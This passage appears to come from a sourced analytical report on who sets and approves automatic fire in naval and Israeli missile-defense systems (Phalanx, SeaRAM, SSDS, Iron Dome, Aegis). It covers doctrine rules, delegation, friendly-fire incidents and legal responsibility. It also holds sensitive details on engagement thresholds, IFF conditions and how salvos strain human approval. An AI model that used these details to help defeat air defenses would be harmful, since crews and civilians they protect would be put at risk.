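The operator does much more when the target is a boat. Early Phalanx guns had a crude, manually controlled surface mode. After suicide bombers in a small boat attacked the destroyer USS Cole in 2000, the Navy wanted a better one. The current model, Block 1B, has an infrared camera. *Last line of defense*, a page by the maker, RTX, says operators can visually track and identify targets before engaging them. The camera also helps with helicopters and other slow aircraft.

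In surface mode the gun fires bursts of 50 rounds, each lasting about a second or less, and pauses between them to check whether the target is destroyed. Naval Gazing says the search radar continues to look for missiles during this time, and the system is ready to shoot them down automatically. The same operator can therefore be authorizing fire at a boat (in the loop) while only supervising automatic fire at a missile (on the loop).

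### SeaRAM fires missiles instead

SeaRAM replaces the Phalanx gun with a launcher for 11 small, short-range guided missiles called Rolling Airframe Missiles (RAM). The U.S. Navy says in *SeaRAM Close-In Weapon System (CIWS) Anti-Ship Missile Defense System* (2021) that the mount keeps the Phalanx radar, camera and ability to evaluate threats. It can automatically detect, evaluate, track and engage antiship missiles and fast aircraft, then assess the result. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, describes it as a standalone system that also has its own electronic warfare sensors.

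Unlike an ordinary RAM launcher, SeaRAM can find its targets without the ship's combat system, so it suits smaller ships and can protect a destroyer whose main radar is busy with ballistic missiles. The Navy installed it first on a littoral combat ship, a small warship for coastal waters, and later on several destroyers.

SeaRAM's range is officially secret. Seaforces Online's *RIM-116 RAM Rolling Airframe Missile* reports that a Raytheon representative publicly put the range of the newest missile, Block 2B, at 10 nautical miles (18.5 km). The Navy's 2021 fact file lists only older versions on SeaRAM, so the range may be shorter on many ships.

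In principle, a longer-range weapon has less need for automatic fire. A missile flying at 300 m/s takes 62 seconds to cover 18.5 km, so an officer could spend 15 seconds deciding and still fire when it is almost 14 km away. At 1,000 m/s, the missile covers the same distance in 18.5 seconds, and a 15-second decision would leave only 3.5 seconds before impact.

The mount can fire only at what its sensors have found. If its radar picks up a missile at 9.1 km, the distance at which NavWeaps says the 1988 gun ranked its targets, a subsonic missile is 30 seconds away. Newer radars may detect missiles farther away, but DOT&E's 2016 report found that SeaRAM's electronic warfare sensors kept it from using the Block 2 missile to its full capability.

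Longer reach also puts more friendly aircraft at risk. SeaRAM's 18.5 km radius covers about 150 times the area of Phalanx's 1.5 km radius, and around a carrier it could include aircraft waiting to land. The Navy's description of SeaRAM mentions no IFF check. Firing without one is tolerable for a gun that reaches 1.5 km, but much harder to defend at ten times that distance. An operator who notices a mistake can also stop a gun mid-burst. A RAM homes on its target's heat or radar emissions, so after launch the operator can probably only hold back the next missile.

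There is little public evidence on how well SeaRAM works. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, reported to Congress in December 2016 that the Navy had deployed it on destroyers without any operational testing. The Navy had run its own trials, including some aboard USS Porter off Spain, but DOT&E judged that they had produced too little data, and used targets too unlike advanced missiles, to measure how well SeaRAM could defend a destroyer.

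### The Ship Self-Defense System

Aircraft carriers and large amphibious ships use the Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS) instead of Aegis. SSDS combines reports from the ship's radars and assigns weapons to targets. Prengaman and colleagues published the error rates tolerated for this system. *Close-In Weapon System Radar* describes two ways of using it. As a decision aid, SSDS shows the operators a "recommend engage" display. In automatic mode, it fires the weapons, jams the attacker's radar, launches decoys or does several of these at once.

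On these ships the officers do set rules, in doctrine statements much like those of Aegis. Prengaman and colleagues printed a sample, whose main entries for RAM and Phalanx are these:

| Condition | RAM | Phalanx |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Unknown | Unknown |
| Invalid Mode 4 replies | 1 | 0 |
| Minimum speed | 500 knots | 500 knots |
| Tactical response | Normal | Sensitive |
| Automation level | Auto | Auto |
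| Missiles authorized | 2 | Not applicable |

The sample appears to require one failed challenge in Mode 4, the encrypted IFF, before the ship launches a RAM and none before it fires the gun. That would make sense, since a target within the gun's range is seconds from the ship, and a missile launched in error can do more harm than gunfire. The sample also suggests that a Phalanx under SSDS control can have an IFF condition, although the mount has none of its own, and that officers can set the required number of failed challenges to zero.

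The minimum speed of 500 knots (257 m/s) would exempt the friendly fighter, which was flying at 340 knots. It would also exempt every slow drone, which the crew would have to handle some other way. In the same sample, which the designers printed only as an illustration, decoys are set to "Semi-auto" and both weapons to "Auto", so the crew must approve launching a decoy but not firing either weapon.

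Before SSDS applies a statement, it checks the track's quality score, which is the logarithm of the average number of hours between false tracks of that kind. If a radar produces a false track of a certain quality once every 24 hours, a new track of that quality starts at log 24, or 1.38. Later detections raise the score and missed ones lower it. When the score reaches the threshold for a weapon and the track meets the statement's other conditions, SSDS orders the engagement.

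False missile launches must be ten times rarer than false gun engagements. Because the score is a logarithm, this puts the missile's threshold exactly one point above the gun's, whatever the value of x, the secret number in the tolerated error rates. Officers change this gap when they pick different tactical responses for the two weapons, as in the sample.

Phalanx also helps raise the score. A rotating search radar may need several seconds for each new look at a target, and a fast missile can travel far in that time. The first version of SSDS can therefore point a Phalanx tracking radar at a doubtful track. That radar's rapid, precise measurements quickly raise the score of a real target, and SSDS can then launch a RAM, even if the Phalanx itself never fires.

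Prengaman and colleagues reported that SSDS, in fully automatic mode, successfully defended a test ship with nobody aboard against supersonic targets. DOT&E found that in a later trial, before mid-2016, the second version of SSDS "failed to properly evaluate its engagement doctrine" for an incoming raid of test targets. That fault is serious because officers' control over automatic fire depends on the computer applying their statements correctly. The Navy is now developing a new version, Baseline 12, with what DOT&E calls major changes to engagement doctrine. DOT&E reported that the Navy planned to begin operational tests of it in the fiscal year that started in October 2026.

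### Phalanx on land

In 2004 the US Army asked for a way to stop the rockets and mortar shells hitting its bases in Iraq. Raytheon put a Phalanx on a trailer with a generator, and the first two reached Iraq in May 2005, according to NavWeaps. The U.S. Army's *Weapon Systems 2011* (2011) says the Army fielded the intercepting gun from 2005 to 2007. At the peak, at least 40 were in Iraq, according to Naval Gazing.

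The land gun relies on the Army's sensors and command network. According to Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS*, once those sensors detect a shell, the network sounds alarms for exposed soldiers, predicts the shell's path, ranks the targets and gives the gun a direction to search.

The land-based Phalanx can fire with or without a soldier clearing each shot. In a 2007 briefing, Raytheon listed three ways to run it: with a person in the loop, autonomously, or integrated with other systems. RTX says the infrared camera can help identify and confirm incoming threats on land, which fits the first option. The list does not show which option crews in Iraq used.

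The land version also uses different ammunition, because rounds that miss may fall on houses rather than into the sea. Raytheon's briefing warned that the standard naval round could be lethal. The land gun instead fires explosive shells that destroy themselves when their tracer burns out. According to NavWeaps, one type is effective against mortar shells out to 2,000 m, which it reaches in 3.69 seconds. A three-second burst at the full rate fires 225 shells, so self-destruction matters even when the gun hits its target, but it does not protect a helicopter that the gun has mistaken for a threat.

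### Who wrote the rules

| System | Who sets the firing conditions | What the crew chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | The ship's crew, with the captain's approval | Which doctrine statements to activate, and whether the key is on green |
| Phalanx or SeaRAM alone | Mostly the designers | For Phalanx, stand-by, manual or automatic, and reportedly the speed limits |
| SSDS | The ship's officers, using response levels that the designers defined | Statements for each sector around the ship, sensitivity, and automatic or semi-automatic fire |
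| Phalanx on land | Not public in detail | A person in the loop, autonomous or integrated operation |

A captain with only a standalone Phalanx, much like the Patriot crews of 2003, chooses among modes whose rules other people wrote years before. The crew has no overlapping statements to interpret, and the gun's short range limits the harm a bad rule can do. But a captain who expects friendly aircraft nearby can't write an exception for them, and the main remedy is to take the gun out of automatic mode.

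Links between systems are making these differences less clear. The National Research Council's *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) called the original Phalanx completely autonomous, but noted that the Navy had since integrated it into SSDS and some Aegis systems. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025) describes continuing work at Dahlgren to connect Phalanx with Aegis, and quotes an Aegis program director who still values having an "independent defense system" aboard. On a destroyer where the gun remains independent, the Aegis setting alone does not determine whether the ship will fire by itself. The crew could have Aegis in Semi-Auto, with a person approving every missile, while the Phalanx is in AAW automatic.

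## What does an Iron Dome crew set, and what does it still approve?

Iron Dome's computer has to predict where a target will land. A ship's defenses mostly don't need to, because they treat a missile heading toward the ship as a threat. Iron Dome defends towns with open ground between them, mainly against unguided rockets. Many of those rockets will hit nothing, so the crew can let them fall.

### From radar echo to launch

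A battery consists of a radar, a battle management center and three or four launchers, each holding up to 20 Tamir interceptors, according to CSIS's *Iron Dome (Israel)*. The radar detects a rocket in flight, and the computer forms a track and predicts the point of impact. An unguided rocket follows a predictable curve once its motor burns out. Ignoring air resistance, the distance it still has to cover is:

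distance = horizontal speed × (v + √(v² + 2gh)) / g

Here v is the rocket's upward speed, h is its height and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². Suppose the radar finds a rocket 2,000 m up, climbing at 200 m/s and moving forward at 250 m/s. It will land in 49 seconds, 12.3 km farther on. If the radar has underestimated both speeds by 1 percent, the rocket will land about 210 m beyond the predicted point. A rocket predicted to land in a field could therefore hit a house, so somebody has to decide how wide a margin to leave around each town.

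The computer then compares the impact point with the areas the battery defends. According to Defense Update's *Iron Dome Battle management Demonstrated*, an undated trade-press account, the display marks a threatening rocket in red. Within a few seconds, the computer calculates more than 800 possible interceptions, which differ in launcher, interceptor and meeting point. It searches for one that destroys the rocket outside the defended area and avoids no-fire zones and friendly aircraft. The head of mPrest, which wrote the software, described a similar process in Globes' *Iron Dome developer* in November 2012, but put the figure at hundreds of solutions in about one second. He added that the software gives priority to interceptions at high altitude and over open ground, where falling debris does less harm.

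According to Defense Update, the system proposes the best plan and "requests the operator's permission" to launch. The operator can approve it, pick another suggested plan, or override the computer and assign a particular launcher. Once launched, the Tamir interceptor flies to the planned meeting point, finds the rocket with its own radar and explodes close to it.

By the counts below, Iron Dome automatically holds fire against most rockets, so they never reach the approval step. *A Laws of War Review of Contemporary Land-Based Missile Defence System* (Block, 2017) cites a count by the Israeli analyst Yiftah Shapir in which Iron Dome deliberately ignored 875 of 1,506 rockets during the November 2012 fighting with Hamas. CSIS reports that in the summer of 2014 the system selected only about 800 of some 4,500 rockets and mortar shells for interception.

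### What people decide beforehand

The choice of defended areas matters most. The system doesn't propose intercepting a rocket predicted to land outside them, so that earlier choice means nobody will shoot at the rocket unless an operator steps in. Defense Update also lists no-fire zones, areas where a rocket can safely fall, and protected airspace where the crew must take extra care with aircraft. Who draws these boundaries, and how often they change, is not public.

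Commanders also choose the position and angle of the radars, as an Israeli air defense colonel told The Jerusalem Post after the June 2025 war with Iran. They set the system's sensitivity too. The Israeli military has used that term publicly without defining it, but it probably means how much evidence the computer needs before it classifies an object as a rocket. If so, the setting resembles the choice between "Normal" and "Sensitive" responses in the US Navy's Ship Self-Defense System.

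Finally, a policy sets how freely the battery fires interceptors. Brigadier General Zvika Haimovich, then head of Israel's air defenses, said in 2018 that in quiet times he would intercept threats he would let through in an emergency, and would send two interceptors at one threat if necessary (Zitun, *Iron Dome system triggered due to 'system oversensitivity'*). Warships, by contrast, usually keep automatic fire off in peacetime. A Tamir interceptor fired at nothing mostly wastes money, though in a long war a battery that fires at every doubtful track could run out of interceptors.

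These settings are hard to change during heavy fighting. In a 2021 commentary for CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, Joanna van der Merwe argued that Israel updates Iron Dome as it learns of new tactics, but too slowly to help at the peak of a battle. An attacker who finds the limits of the settings, for instance by firing from so close that no interceptor can arrive in time, may be able to exploit them for days.

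### Machine-gun fire, March 2018

Late on Sunday, March 25, 2018, Iron Dome batteries launched a salvo of interceptors during a Hamas live-fire exercise in Gaza. Sirens sent thousands of people in southern Israel to shelters. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) soon announced that nobody had fired rockets at Israel and that machine-gun fire had set off the alarms.

Press accounts disagree about the number of interceptors launched. Ahronheim (2018), in *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction*, and Guttman (2018), in *IDF official*, both give 10. The War Zone's *Watch Iron Dome Accidentally Launch 11 Interceptors At Machine Gun Fire* gives 11, while Gross, in *$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing*, reports about 20. Ten or eleven is more likely, since three of the four reports give those numbers and Ahronheim says residents' videos showed close to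 a dozen launches. The total cost was then probably about half a million dollars. Guttman gives the same $1 million total as Gross, with half as many missiles, because Guttman prices each at $100,000. CSIS describes that price as an early estimate that later ones roughly halved.

Haimovich explained the launch to reporters the next day. The military had raised the system's sensitivity because it expected demonstrations in Gaza in the following weeks. The radar then picked up something flying toward the community of Zikim that behaved "like a ballistic missile in every way". The range was 5 km, and the crew had five seconds to decide. Haimovich said there had been no human or technical error and that the battery commander had made the right decision.

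The explanation is plausible because a bullet is also an unguided object that follows a curve, so the software could have predicted its path correctly but misidentified it. But "no human error" is true only if you ignore whoever chose the setting. Haimovich told reporters that the air force always tries to balance sensitivity against false alarms, and this time it had deliberately changed that balance.

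The crew's approval didn't correct the mistake. An officer with five seconds and a track heading for a village had little to go on besides the computer's classification, and Haimovich said that he "did not care" at the time whether the object was a mortar, a rocket or heavy machine-gun fire. Such approval can catch a plainly absurd launch, but it is much less useful when the error looks like a real threat.

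Israeli tanks also shelled two Hamas positions that night, possibly in part because of the false alarm. Gross suggests that the army may have wrongly believed the exercise was aimed at Israel.

### Who releases the interceptor?

Haimovich's account implies that a person decided to launch. The Jerusalem Post's *From North to South, these Iron Dome teams allowed Israel to control* gives the fullest description of that decision, based on interviews with two Iron Dome officers in early 2024. Lieutenant O, whose battery covered Haifa, said that the officer in charge of the shift gives "the approval to fire an interceptor against the target" and sometimes lets a target go. The officer sometimes has only three to five seconds to decide, but can have much longer. Lieutenant O once asked a more senior official for permission before shooting down a surveillance drone.

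Scholars have described Iron Dome as more automatic. Richemond-Barak and Feinberg (2016), in *The Irony of the Iron Dome*, write that systems of this type can identify, track and engage targets "without human interference". Block says that people manage Iron Dome, but that its designers gave it an "automated setting" because so many rockets can arrive without warning.

| Date | Source | Whose account | What it says about launch |
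|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Globes | Head of the software maker | The software picks the best interception; approval not mentioned |
| Undated | Defense Update | Trade press | The operator approves, then the battery fires |
| 2016 | Richemond-Barak and Feinberg | Scholars of law and security | The system can engage without a person |
| 2017 | Block | Legal scholar | An automated setting, with people supervising |
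| 2018 | Zitun | Israel's air defense chief | "We had five seconds to decide" |
| 2024 | The Jerusalem Post | Serving Iron Dome officer | The shift's officer approves fire |

Some of the disagreement is about words. Richemond-Barak and Feinberg say the legal scholar Michael Schmitt classes Iron Dome as a "human-supervised" weapon, but in a footnote they say he puts it "in the loop". Block also uses both labels. The labels therefore can't show whether Iron Dome waits for a person's approval.

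The software maker's account fits either version, because choosing the best interception is different from launching the interceptor. A battery commander's remark in the IDF's *The Faces Behind the Success of the Iron Dome* that the system "doesn't work by itself" also fits either version, because the commander was praising the soldiers' hard work rather than describing a launch procedure. The IDF's *Clear Skies Ahead* (2017) describes another commander tracking interceptors in flight from the command center, but does not mention who launched them.

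The statements from 2018 and 2024 deserve the most weight because they come from people who ran the system and concern actual engagements. They indicate that an officer normally approves the launch, which makes Iron Dome's usual practice resemble Auto SM on an Aegis ship. The scholars may still be right about what the system can do, since removing the request for permission would be a small technical step once the computer has chosen an interception. Block's "automated setting" may do just that. But neither officer described using such a setting, and its existence alone would not show that crews rely on it.

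Individual approval is hardest during a large salvo. Van der Merwe reports that militants fired as many as 130 rockets in a single attack in May 2021. If 42 percent of them threatened defended areas, the same share that Iron Dome did not ignore in November 2012, a crew would have about 55 decisions to make. At three seconds each, one officer would need 165 seconds, more than three times the 49 seconds available in the earlier example. Eight officers sharing the work could finish in about 21 seconds. An mPrest brochure that Block cites shows two interception officers in each control center, so four batteries could supply eight officers, if both officers in each center may approve fire and the batteries divide the targets perfectly.

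Crews could therefore approve each interception in a large salvo individually, but only barely. They may instead approve several at once or switch to automatic launch, and no public account establishes which method they use. An opinion article in The Jerusalem Post argues that when hundreds of missiles arrive together "no human can realistically and truly approve each interception". The article also says that Iron Dome launches the interceptor "or recommends launch", without specifying which.

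The attack of October 7, 2023, put crews under this pressure for hours. Lieutenant N, who took over a battery near Gaza that morning, told The Jerusalem Post that militants fired around 3,000 rockets in four hours. That averages about one every five seconds across all the batteries in range, though the rockets would have come in bursts. N described the work as "all automatic in your head", meaning a trained officer's reflexes, but the remark also suggests that each approval may have involved little deliberation.

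### Friendly drones and a fighter

Predicting the point of impact helps only with objects that can't steer. A drone can turn at any time, so the crew can't tell from its present course where it will end up. The crew also has to work out whose drone it is.

In May 2021, during 11 days of fighting in Gaza, an Iron Dome battery shot down an Israeli Skylark, a small surveillance drone. The War Zone's *Israel Admits Iron Dome Battery Shot Down One Of Its Own Drones* reports that the IDF confirmed the loss and said it was investigating, but gave no cause. Defense Mirror's *Israel's Iron Dome Shoots Own Drone* cites a report in the newspaper Haaretz that the operators mistook the drone for a hostile aircraft. If so, people made the identification error, though the computer may have presented the drone to them as a threat.

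One version of the Skylark drone weighs about 7 kg. The War Zone considers it very unlikely that a drone of that size carries IFF equipment or even a civilian transponder. Without either, the crew can recognize a friendly drone only by knowing where Israeli units are flying theirs.

An Iron Dome interceptor nearly hit an Israeli F-15 in the same conflict. Israel Hayom's *Iron Dome missile almost hit Israeli F-15 during Gaza conflict* (2021) reports that a battery fired the interceptor after mistaking the fighter for a target. Israel National News, citing Israel's Channel 12, instead reports that the battery crew fired at a rocket and the interceptor then locked onto the fighter, which had entered the area. In both versions, the battery crew noticed and triggered the interceptor's self-destruct. The F-15 landed safely with shrapnel damage that the aircrew had not noticed in flight.

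In the first version, a better decision before launch would have prevented the danger. In the second, the decision to fire was correct, and only the crew's ability to destroy the interceptor in flight saved the aircraft. The IDF called it a complex incident in which the air force was attacking in Gaza while intercepting thousands of missiles, which doesn't show which version is correct.

Misidentifications continued. In May 2022 the IDF said that Iron Dome had fired at a misidentified Israeli "platform" (Ahronheim 2022, *Israeli military downs drone over Gaza Strip*). In June 2024 a battery destroyed another Skylark near Shlomi, on the Lebanese border. Senior officers told Calcalist that such errors had already brought down several drones from the same unit (*Iron Dome's new nemesis*). The IDF has not released a total.

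Michigan Public (2024) reported that radar along the Lebanese border can mistake birds for drones, producing many false alarms. A senior officer described the policy to Calcalist as "when there is doubt, we launch" and admitted that batteries had fired at flocks whose height, speed and faint radar echo resembled a drone's.

That policy is tolerable when the only loss from a mistake is a $50,000 interceptor, a small drone or some cranes. But Calcalist also reports that Israeli fighters and helicopters hunt drones in the same airspace, so a mistake could kill a crew. Drones at least fly slowly, so an officer often has time to check with other units or ask for permission, as Lieutenant O did. When the target is a rocket, the officer has better evidence but less time to use it.

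### Practice in 2025 and 2026

During the June 2025 war with Iran, crews still worked in the control center. Ynet's *'Failures happen, you can't stop'* describes shifts of about three and a half hours, with five soldiers in a trailer: a commander, a technician and the soldiers who handle interceptions. The 2011 mPrest brochure also shows five posts, so years of upgrades had apparently not shrunk the crew. This is weak evidence that people had kept their part in the decision. The battery's commander said that tasks on each shift depended on whether the crew expected rockets or drones.

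The Israel Ministry of Defense's *Iron Dome Receives Additional Upgrade* (June 30, 2026) reports successful tests of upgrades that help the system handle higher rates and volumes of fire. The tests also linked Iron Beam, a laser weapon, to Iron Dome's battle management center. The ministry did not say who approves a launch or a laser shot. Larger salvos leave less time for each approval, and a second weapon adds another choice, so both increase the pressure to leave more to the computer.

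Small drones threaten the batteries themselves. In May 2026 Ynet reported that Hezbollah had released video of explosive drones striking an Iron Dome battery.

### C-Dome at sea

Israel also puts Iron Dome on warships, under the name C-Dome. The military declared the first version operational in 2017 after a test against Grad rockets, fired singly and in barrages, according to CSIS's *Naval Iron Dome is Declared Operational*. Only the corvette INS Lahav carried it at the time. The navy later installed it on its newer Sa'ar 6 corvettes, and the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Another step towards achieving final operational capability of the "Naval Iron Dome"* (2023) reported successful tests on those ships.

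C-Dome first shot down a target in combat in April 2024, when a drone flew toward the Red Sea port of Eilat from the east. Videos show a corvette launching at least two interceptors, according to The War Zone's *Israel's Ship-Based Iron Dome Just Got Its First Combat Kill*. In a press release carried in Naval News' *Rafael's C-Dome Performs First Combat Interception* (2024), the manufacturer, Rafael, said the target had threatened strategic sites in southern Israel. The ship was therefore defending the land behind it, though a drone had almost struck a Sa'ar 6 the week before.

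In a statement quoted by Breaking Defense, the IDF said naval forces identified the target, but it did not say who or what released the interceptors. C-Dome uses the same interceptor as Iron Dome, but its crews may not follow the same approval procedure as crews on land.

The calculation is also harder for a ship, because the computer would have to predict the ship's position as well as the rocket's. During the 49-second flight in the earlier example, a corvette moving at 20 knots would travel about 500 m, so an unguided rocket aimed at its position at launch could miss widely, and one aimed elsewhere could hit it. The predicted landing point is of little use against a guided antiship missile, which can change course.

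## Who may switch automatic fire on?

Scharre writes in *Army of None* that only the captain of an Aegis ship may activate the doctrine statements that control its weapons. The captain can give that power to the tactical action officer on watch, but only in writing, as part of the ship's official orders. Scharre learned this from Galluch, who had commanded the destroyer USS Ramage.

A doctrine review board, made up of the officers and senior enlisted sailors who work on Aegis, drafts the statements, and the captain later approves them. When the ship reaches its operating area, the crew first tests the statements with the key on red to find anything in the ordinary surroundings that would set off a launch.

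### Passing the power to the watch

Delegation matters because the captain may be asleep when an attack begins. A missile flying at 1,000 m/s reaches the ship about 25 seconds after crossing the radar horizon, too soon for the captain to wake up and get to the combat information center. Without a written delegation, a ship attacked at night would have automatic missile fire only if the captain had activated it before going to bed.

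Navy rules confirm part of Galluch's account. Under the U.S. Navy's *OPNAVINST 3120.32D* (2012), an instruction on how ships organize their crews, the TAO directs the use of weapons "when authorized by the commanding officer", so the TAO's authority comes from the captain. The passage on the TAO doesn't require a written authorization, although the same instruction requires one before a command duty officer may take over from the officer in charge of the bridge. The requirement Galluch described probably comes from other orders.

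In an emergency, if the captain is not present, the executive officer, who is the ship's second in command, may direct the TAO and must relieve the TAO if that seems necessary. The executive officer could presumably order the TAO to use a power that the captain had already delegated. It is less clear whether the executive officer could activate Auto-Special if the captain had delegated nothing.

The instruction sets the normal watch at four hours, so several officers may serve as TAO in one day. A captain who delegates to the TAO on watch has to trust all of them, and they will usually have much less experience than the captain. Galluch, for example, had 18 years of experience and had served on three other Aegis ships when he took command of Ramage.

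### Battle orders

A captain puts such delegations into battle orders, the ship's standing instructions for combat. *Battle Orders*, a training slide for future captains from the Navy's Surface Warfare Officers School, asks them to state in these orders how much latitude the TAO will have over weapons release. It also lists "equipment mode selection" among the orders' minimum contents.

The slides for Surface Warfare Officers School's lesson *Battle Orders References* cite a tactical note from 1994, so they date from that year or later, and they probably predate the Aegis software now at sea. They are also written for captains of every class of ship. They therefore can't confirm the procedure for Auto-Special but, like Galluch, they describe the captain deciding beforehand, in writing, how freely the TAO may fire.

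Battle orders can also change the settings of many weapons at once. The Surface Warfare Officers School's *Ship Systems Configuration* recommends assigning weapon settings to four postures, named "three", "two", "one" and "tactical", the last for heightened readiness. A captain could, for example, set Phalanx to stand-by in posture three and to automatic in the tactical posture. Anyone with permission to order the tactical posture could then switch on automatic fire without mentioning the gun.

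Besides the standing orders, the captain writes daily combat intentions, which include an estimate of the current situation. Surface Warfare Officers School's *Battle Orders Required Contents* warns that watch teams will rely on this estimate more than on any other source. A TAO who has read that the captain expects an attack tonight will probably use a delegated power sooner than one who has the same power but has read that the area is quiet. The school's *Fighting Notebook* slide recommends keeping a summary of the rules of engagement and a set of threat timelines with the orders, which would give the TAO a firmer basis for the decision.

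Superiors did not always check what a captain had delegated in the ship's battle orders. According to the Surface Warfare Officers School's *Battle Orders Who Evaluates Them?*, the school made the first thorough review, and trainers afloat used a checklist. The battle group's commander might also review the orders, but not always. The school's instructors expected the best review to come from the ship's own senior officers and watch teams, who would have to fight by the orders.

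### Limits from outside the ship

A captain's power to activate an automatic-fire rule doesn't make every shot under it lawful. US forces work under standing rules of engagement, and higher commanders can add supplemental measures. The Navy manual text *Purpose And Scope* requires unit commanders at every level to train their people in when and how to use force in self-defense.

In a carrier strike group, another officer usually directs air defense for all the ships. Air defense commanders commonly give one of three standard orders. Under "weapons free", units may fire at anything they haven't identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold", only in self-defense or on a direct order. Each order must comply with the rules of engagement.

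These orders affect which doctrine statements a captain can sensibly use. The invented statement in the Aegis example makes the system fire at unknown tracks, which fits "weapons free". Under "weapons tight", the captain could justify it only as self-defense, by arguing that a fast, low track about to pass within 3 km of the ship shows hostile intent. That argument is strong if the track is a missile but weak if it is a returning fighter.

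If the captain also wants to protect a carrier 10 km away, and rewrites the statement to cover tracks heading for the carrier, self-defense may no longer be enough authority. Under U.S. Air Force doctrine, the right of self-defense is inherent in all rules of engagement, but it "may or may not extend to defense of others". Special instructions normally settle whether it does. The strike group's orders can therefore widen the captain's choice as well as narrow it.

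A higher commander may even take away the right to fire in self-defense. US Army Patriot units work under Air Force control. After Patriot crews shot down two friendly jets in 2003, the Air Force barred them from engaging anything without specific permission, even to protect themselves, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, writes that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to ask permission, so the order in effect removed Patriot from combat. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote. His account is hard to reconcile with the Air Force's own doctrine.

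Even the officer who runs a strike group's air defense may not control which aircraft fly in it. The cruiser USS Gettysburg was running its group's air defense in December 2024 when its captain decided to fire on two American fighters. The ship shot one down. *Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) reports that the Navy's investigation found the incident entirely avoidable. Earlier that day, the air wing had used an air defense briefing that the air and missile defense commander had not fully approved. According to the article, the captain was surprised when the strike group reassigned strike jets to defend against drones and missiles, and called up the chain of command to voice concern. People made the decision to fire, but the same lack of coordination would be at least as dangerous with Auto-Special active, because a captain can allow for friendly aircraft only if someone reports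 where they will be.

### Phalanx, other navies and Iron Dome

Phalanx needs no doctrine statement, so whoever sets its mode decides whether it can fire by itself. The school's slide puts mode selection in the battle orders, which suggests the captain decides and the watch carries it out. The captain's decision has little effect unless the watch knows and follows it. The captain of USS Stark said he had the gun in a manual mode, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile*. In fact it was in stand-by.

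Galluch's account applies only to American ships, because other navies that use Aegis or Phalanx set their own rules about who may use the automatic modes. In Britain's Royal Navy, a principal warfare officer fights the ship on the captain's behalf, much as a TAO does, but that similarity doesn't establish who may select an automatic mode there.

In Iron Dome, the Israeli shift officer who approves each launch works with settings that more senior commanders chose, whereas an American captain approves both the rules and their activation. The officers' published accounts don't establish who may turn on the automated setting that Block describes, if batteries have it.

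### Whose intent do the rules carry?

Scharre writes that Aegis rules reflect the captain's intent, whereas the Patriot rules of 2003 reflected the designers' intent, which Patriot crews might not even have understood. The two services also gave the decision to very different people. In the first of the 2003 shootdowns, a 22-year-old second lieutenant just out of training made it.

Hawley reports that an engineer at Patriot's main contractor told him the company had adapted the logic of the automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft fly there, and in a nuclear war commanders would accept almost any risk of error. Patriot worked in crowded lower airspace, where mistakes in identification were much more likely.

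The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but changed its practice after crews used it against Iraqi ballistic missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. By 2003, lieutenants were relying on rules that engineers had first devised for a different weapon and war. Hawley adds that operators could turn Patriot's automatic mode on or off but had few ways to influence its logic. They could not have added an exception for friendly jets even if they had seen the need for one.

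Aegis captains can write exceptions, but those exceptions depend on software that the captains didn't design. In the Gettysburg case, several faults affected the ship's IFF equipment. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that a Navy officer told reporters one IFF problem was "across the board", not limited to cruisers. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies. If a captain's statement spares friendly aircraft but the software fails to show that an aircraft is friendly, the ship may fire on it. Scharre's contrast describes who chooses the conditions, but it is a less reliable guide to whose decisions determine the result.

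A board drafts the statements that express the captain's intent, and a captain who takes command during a deployment may inherit statements that a predecessor approved. Testing them in the operating area is a sensible check, but it works best for mistakes that ordinary traffic often reveals.

It works badly for rare ones. In the earlier example, a carrier recovers 100 aircraft a day and one flight in a thousand returns without a correct identity. If each such flight would match the statement, the chance that a test of n days reveals nothing is:

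P(no warning) = 0.999^(100n)

The chance of seeing no failure in three days is 74 percent, so most crews would finish the test believing that the statement was safe. They would need about 30 days to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the problem at least once. The formula also assumes that failures occur independently, but a fault in the ship's own equipment could remove the identities of many aircraft on the same night, after weeks without a failure.

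An enemy's behavior is even harder to test, because the crew can only guess at it before the fight. Hawley calls automated rules "brittle" when they cannot handle unusual or ambiguous situations, and leaves those situations to operators with the time and skill to step in. A captain can predict fairly well what one statement will do to the tracks the board had in mind. The captain is much less able to predict what will happen when statements overlap, equipment is faulty or the enemy is inventive, and approving the rules doesn't change that.

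### Who answers for an automatic shot?

In the U.S. Navy, the captain has the authority to switch automatic fire on. Navy Regulations make the captain's responsibility for the ship "absolute", and under their chapter on captains, *The Commanding Officer*, a captain who delegates authority keeps that responsibility. Pyle, a Navy lawyer, argues in *The Culture of Command* (2019), written at the Naval War College, that the same rule should apply when the captain delegates to a machine.

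Pyle starts with the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS Fitzgerald with a merchant ship, which killed seven sailors. While the captain slept, the officer on the bridge misjudged the other ship and, against procedure, did not call him. The Navy still removed the captain from command and charged him, though it later dropped the charges. Pyle argues that if captains are held responsible for a person who may ignore orders, they should also be held responsible for a machine, which acts within limits that people programmed.

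A computer may apply a rule in exactly the same way every time and still surprise the captain, so Pyle's description of such machines as "predictable" is the weak point. Under the invented statement, the computer would fire on every friendly fighter that met the conditions, but a captain who had never thought of a failed transponder would not expect it to fire on any.

Pyle also quotes the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, who objects that command responsibility governs relations between people and so can't cover machines. The objection matters less for Aegis than it might for a machine that learns its own rules. The captain approved the statement and activated it, or authorized someone to do so. Holding the captain responsible for that act doesn't require treating the computer as a subordinate. Pyle makes a similar distinction, placing Phalanx among weapons that respond to a fixed checklist.

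Criminal guilt is a separate, narrower question. Pyle describes three ways it can arise, and the last column of the table applies each to a captain whose Auto-Special statement has caused a friendly pilot's death.

| Legal theory | What makes the captain guilty | The friendly fighter |
|---|---|---|
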